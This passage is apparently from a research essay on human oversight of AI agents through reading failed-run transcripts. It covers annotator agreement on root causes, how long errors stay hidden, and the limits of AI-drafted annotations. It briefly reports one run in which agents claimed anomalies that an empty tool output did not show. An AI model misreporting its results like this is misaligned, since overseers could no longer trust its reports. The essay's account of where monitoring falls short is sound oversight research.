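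A program can choose common and rare situations without value estimates by counting how often each one occurs. This mixture was among the best in Sequeira and Gervasio's study. But their Frogger agents could distinguish at most 1,296 situations, since they saw one of six things in each of four directions. A coding agent rarely encounters the same situation twice, so someone would first have to decide which situations are similar enough to count together.

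## What happens when people read whole agent transcripts

Selected excerpts save time, but an overseer can't be sure what they leave out. People who annotate datasets of failed agent runs shouldn't have that problem, because they receive the complete transcript. They usually also know that the run failed, so any remaining difficulty comes from reading the transcript.

### The cost of reading everything

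*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes Trajel, a dataset of 225 runs in which teams of AI agents answered questions about industrial equipment. Reviewers looked for claims and actions that the record didn't support and noted where each began. They spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run and 37 to 50 person-hours in total.

Longer runs take much more time to annotate. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science graduate students annotated failed runs of coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. The 1,140 runs in the final dataset average 156 steps, and a typical annotation took 30 to 40 minutes. At that pace, the 1,343 valid annotations from the main stage took roughly 670 to 900 hours.

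The students still can't have read every word. Transcripts in the middle third of the travel-planning runs by length have 130,000 to 186,000 characters each, which would take an hour and a half to two hours to read at six characters a word and 250 words a minute. The students had AI-written summaries to help them navigate. In effect, each student chose an excerpt, as the surgical experts did when they fast-forwarded through full-length videos.

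Search agents produce even more text. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. A run averages 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which would take more than three hours to read at the same pace. Web pages and search results account for about 49,000 of those tokens, so someone who read only the agent's reasoning could finish in about 45 minutes. But in a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved material, usually before the agent made its critical error. An overseer who skipped that material might wrongly conclude that the agent never found the answer.

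Transcripts can be too long for AI models as well. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate failed runs but dropped seven transcripts longer than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass."

### Judging the result and finding the cause

People agree well about whether an agent completed its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. Graduate students judged whether each run met every item on a checklist, and for three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs. The two students agreed on 89%, 98% and 99% of these runs, with Cohen's kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of .77, .88 and .86. The kappas are lower than the percentages suggest because these agents failed most of their tasks. For the agent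 with 99% agreement, two people guessing "pass" and "fail" at the same rates as the students would have agreed about 90% of the time.

These figures cover only the overall verdict, but the students also marked the step that caused each failure. The checklist probably made the verdict easier because it split one broad question into several narrow ones.

Agreement about the cause varies much more. In *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators independently looked for the earliest step responsible for each failure. Any two of them chose the same step 91% of the time on the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench, and 67% of the time on the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, where runs were about four times as long. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more annotators, was .91 on τ²-Bench and .67 on SWE-Bench Pro.

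Even 67% overstates the agreement, because the researchers annotated 110 coding runs and then dropped the 24 in which all three annotators chose different steps. In every run they kept, at least one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, so agreement could not be below 33%. If the dropped runs count as complete disagreement, agreement over all 110 falls to 52%.

Zhang and colleagues found even less agreement. They compared 310 pairs of annotations, each pair made by two people reading the same run. The two people chose the same step in 40% of the pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38%.

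| Judgment | Runs | Average steps | Agreement between two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | Desktop tasks (Hu and colleagues) | 60 | 89% to 99% | .77 to .88 |
| Which step caused the failure? | Customer service (*TRAJDEBUG*) | 29 | 91% | .91 |
| Which step caused the failure? | Coding (*TRAJDEBUG*) | 120 | 67%, or 52% with dropped runs | .67 |
| Which step caused the failure? | Mixed tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 156 | 40% | not given |

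Agreement about the cause falls as the runs get longer, but the table can't show how much of the decline comes from length, because the datasets also differ in the kind of work, how steps are counted, and what annotators saw. The *TRAJDEBUG* annotators saw which tests or requirements the agent had failed, along with three AI models' guesses at the responsible step. The students in the last row saw whether the agent had failed and received AI summaries, but no suggestions about the cause. The table does show that finding the cause isn't always harder than judging the result, since annotators of the short customer-service runs agreed about the cause as well as other annotators agreed about completion.

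### Why annotators choose different steps

When two annotators in Zhang and colleagues' data chose different steps, the steps were within five of each other only 17% of the time. So little of the disagreement came from people recognizing the same mistake but placing its start at different steps.

More often, they seem to have blamed the failure on different mistakes. Many of the runs involved several agents with different roles, such as one that plans a trip and one that books lodging, and the annotators also named the role responsible. Pairs who named the same role chose the same step 59% of the time. Pairs who named different roles chose the same step only 4% of the time, and their choices were typically 42 steps apart.

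A failed run usually contains several errors. In a preliminary study for *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators examined every step of 50 failed runs and found 7.6 errors per run, one of which was the critical error. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, and another 7% had no effect. An annotator therefore has to notice an error, check whether the agent fixed it, and decide whether it mattered. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was .54 on whether a step contained an error and only .38 on what became of the error afterward.

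Practice and better instructions may help readers agree. In Zhang and colleagues' initial trial on 100 runs, pairs of readers chose the same step only 25% of the time. The researchers then improved the procedures for navigating transcripts and recording evidence, without changing the definition of a root cause, and agreement rose to 40% in the main stage. The two stages used different runs, so some of the improvement may have come from easier cases.

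Annotators also need to know exactly what to look for. Wang and colleagues had Claude find the earliest problem that led to each failure. In 37 of 88 runs, that problem came before the step that human annotators had previously marked as the "decisive mistake," the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Both answers could be right. If an agent misreads a date and later books the wrong flight, the misreading is the origin, but correcting the booking would also have prevented the failure.

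### What disagreement does to credit assignment

Agreement between annotators puts an upper limit on their accuracy. If each failure has exactly one responsible step, at most one of two annotators who choose different steps can be right. With 40% agreement, average accuracy can't exceed 70% (0.40 + 0.60/2), even if both annotators are right every time they agree. If they err independently and rarely make the same wrong choice, accuracy is about 63%, the square root of 40%.

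There is no corresponding lower limit, because two annotators can agree on the wrong step. Wang and colleagues found an example in Who&When, a widely used dataset. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter at the model provider crashed the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent produced. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of 25 such runs. Those agents may have made real mistakes, but the labels don't show that the lead agent crashed.

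If a single annotator marks the correct step at most 70% of the time, training that penalizes the marked step will penalize the wrong one at least 30% of the time. This does the most harm when annotators share a habit, such as blaming the step where a problem becomes visible, because the agent then learns to avoid the wrong thing.

Asking for a segment instead of a single step, as in the theory of segment feedback, helps only somewhat. In Zhang and colleagues' data, counting choices within five steps of each other as a match raises agreement only from 40% to 50%. Allowing a gap of up to 20 steps raises it to 62%, but a segment that long may also contain many correct actions.

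A second opinion helps more, but it takes more work. Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle disagreements and reviewed every run before release. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main stage received only one valid annotation, so most runs had no second, independent reading that could reveal a disagreement.

The published labels also leave out some of the hardest cases, which an overseer who has to diagnose every failure would still need to judge. Zhang and colleagues excluded 60 of 1,200 runs, partly because reviewers couldn't settle the cause of some of them. Liang and colleagues kept only search runs in which an annotator could identify and justify the critical error from the transcript.

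### How long an error stays hidden

The annotations also show how far back an overseer may have to read. In Hu and colleagues' desktop runs, a median of 17 steps passed between a root error and the agent's explicit acknowledgment of the failure, and 60% of the errors surfaced only at the final step. A person watching might have noticed earlier or later than the agent did.

Agents often never notice their own errors. Hu and colleagues also restarted agents from points at or after their errors without telling them anything was wrong. The agents recognized a problem in only 20% to 38% of these runs, depending on the model. When agents restarted right at the error and did notice it, they took between 9 and 42 steps on average to do so.

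An overseer who starts reading at the step where the agent first acknowledges a problem, and goes back five steps, would miss the root error in more than half of the runs with a recorded delay. Reading backward from the end can take even longer. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the labeled root error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs it came more than 100 steps before.

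The cause of a failure doesn't reliably appear in any one part of a transcript. Zhao and colleagues found that half of 1,184 failed coding runs had already gone decisively wrong by step 7, but in Liang and colleagues' search runs, 46% of the critical errors came in the final third of the run. A coding agent may misunderstand the task at the start, while a search agent may gather good evidence for an hour and then choose the wrong candidate.

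These delays matter more to someone who hopes to intervene. Half of the coding runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of failure until about step 16. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if the agent was never seen to recover, so a person might still have rescued some of these runs. Even so, an overseer who waits for a visible problem will often be too late to correct it easily.

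### When an AI model marks the suspect passages

Because reading everything takes so long, most of these projects had an AI model read first. Zhang and colleagues used a model only to summarize what happened, not to judge the cause. Liang and colleagues had a model propose suspect regions with reasons, and one annotator per run confirmed, corrected or rejected them. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, which they considered too many to annotate entirely by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations with supporting evidence, and for each failed run two people independently reviewed the whole transcript and settled the labels.

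Those two people agreed closely, with kappas from .78 to .94 on the main labels. However, they had started from the same draft, which can produce a respectable kappa even if neither person reads the transcript. Suppose a draft points to the right step in half of all runs, and two annotators each accept it 80% of the time without checking. They will agree in at least 64% of runs, and in half of those they will agree on the wrong step.

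*TRAJDEBUG* checked whether its annotators were just following the AI guesses they had seen by comparing the final labels with each of the three guesses. The match rates ranged from 53% to 77% on the customer-service runs and from 31% to 56% on the coding runs, so annotators weren't simply following one model. But the rates don't show how often the final label matched at least one of the three guesses, which could be anywhere from 56% to 100% of the time on the coding runs.

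The Trajel review was described as blind, but the file for each run included the AI judge's verdict, which reviewers were told to ignore at first and compare with their own afterward. They disagreed with the judge in 48 of 224 cases about whether a run contained any unsupported claim or action, so they weren't just copying it. The kappa of .46 that Badave and colleagues report measures agreement between the reviewers and the AI judge, so it doesn't show how well two reviewers would agree with each other.

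An AI draft can also make readers more likely to overlook errors that it misses. The judge for Trajel flagged most of the runs in which people found a skipped or invented step in the procedure. It did much worse on subtler errors, identifying only 4 of the 21 runs in which people found faulty logic and 3 of the 17 in which an agent referred to something that had never happened. A reviewer who checked only the flagged passages would have missed most of these subtler errors.

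How much time a draft saves depends on how often it is right. Suppose finding the cause unaided takes 35 minutes and checking a draft takes 10. If the overseer has to search the whole transcript whenever the draft is wrong, drafts save time only if they are right more than 29% of the time (10/35). The best method in Zhang and colleagues' main test matched the human label exactly in 24% of runs, so it would waste time on average. The best in Liang and colleagues' study did so in 45%, which would save about six minutes a run. Newer models may do better, and a near miss can still put the overseer close to the error. These estimates also depend on the overseer being able to tell when a draft is wrong, which is doubtful given the disagreement among annotators.

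*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labeling tool that could help measure these effects. A model answers the same questions as the annotator, who can change any answer, and the tool records whether each final answer came from the person or the model. Researchers could use these records to see how often annotators keep the model's suggestions, and whether they keep wrong ones as readily as right ones. The paper reports 91% agreement, but only between two AI models. They were compared on just 22 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 97%. The paper also reports that a model annotates a run in three to five seconds, but this doesn't show how much time a person saves.

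A simple safeguard is to have annotators label a random sample of runs before they see any draft. If agreement is much lower on that sample, the draft is probably causing some of the agreement on the rest.

### Watching live, reading a summary or checking the result

A supervisor could approve each of an agent's steps as it happens, read a summary, or look only at the finished result. These annotation projects show some of the problems that each approach would cause. They can't show which one helps a person catch the most errors, because none of them randomly assigned people to different displays.

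Someone watching live doesn't know which errors the agent will fix on its own. In the 50 failed runs from the preliminary study for *TRAJDEBUG*, an overseer who stopped the agent at every error would have interrupted it almost eight times per run. About 60% of those interruptions would have been for errors that the agent later repaired or that never mattered.

Experiments with AI readers suggest that errors are harder to diagnose without seeing the later steps. Liang and colleagues had three models look for the critical error in two ways, reading the whole transcript at once or reading it step by step and stopping at the first error they considered decisive. Reading step by step lowered exact accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points with every model. People may respond differently, and a live overseer can still prevent the damage.

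Looking only at the result works when the result can be checked independently. Otherwise, a fluent answer can hide a serious failure. In one Trajel run, the agents had to look for anomalies in a cooling unit's water flow. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agents reported in their final answer that they had found anomalies. A person who read only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it, but anyone who saw the empty output just before it could have caught the mistake. Conversely, Huang and colleagues show a run that reached the correct answer after eight wasted search cycles and a verification step that contradicted the agent's own reasoning.

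Summaries fall in between. *TRAJDEBUG* gives its AI reader full detail on the current step, moderate detail on recent steps and a brief outline of everything earlier. When the researchers instead cut off text that didn't fit, average accuracy on their two sets of runs fell from 39% to 18%. A similar display might help people keep early instructions in view without rereading them, but a summary can omit a detail that later turns out to matter.

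### Testing a label by acting on it

Annotators can agree on the cause of a failure without anyone knowing whether they are right. *TRAJDEBUG* defines the critical error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Annotators identified this step by reading the transcript, and were not required to test their choice by correcting the step and rerunning the agent.

Hu and colleagues came closer to a real test by returning agents to 2,250 points at or after their own errors and letting them continue under three conditions. With no hint, the agents completed the task in 4.5% of cases. When told only that an earlier step contained an error, they succeeded in 6.4%. When also told the step, the application and the type of error that human annotators had identified, they succeeded in 10%. For the three strongest models, the rates were 18% with no hint, 24% with the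 general hint and 37% with the detailed one.

The human labels therefore contained useful information. The test can't show how precise they were, because the agents might have gained nearly as much from being told only the application. An agent's failure to recover doesn't prove that the label was wrong either, since an agent given a correct label may still be unable to undo the error.

Advice based on a wrong diagnosis may be worse than no advice. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed search runs by one model and tried to fix them with AI-written advice. Starting over without advice fixed 9% of them. Resuming at the suspected error fixed 17% with advice from the researchers' own system and 4% with advice from a simpler method that diagnosed errors less accurately. The resumed runs also kept the agent's earlier reasoning, which may have made them harder to fix than runs that started over.

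The same approach could settle disagreements between human annotators. If one person blames step 12 and another blames step 60, researchers could correct each step separately and rerun the agent several times from there. If the agent succeeds as often after correcting step 60 as after correcting step 12, the failure was still avoidable at step 60, and an overseer who had started reading there could have prevented it.
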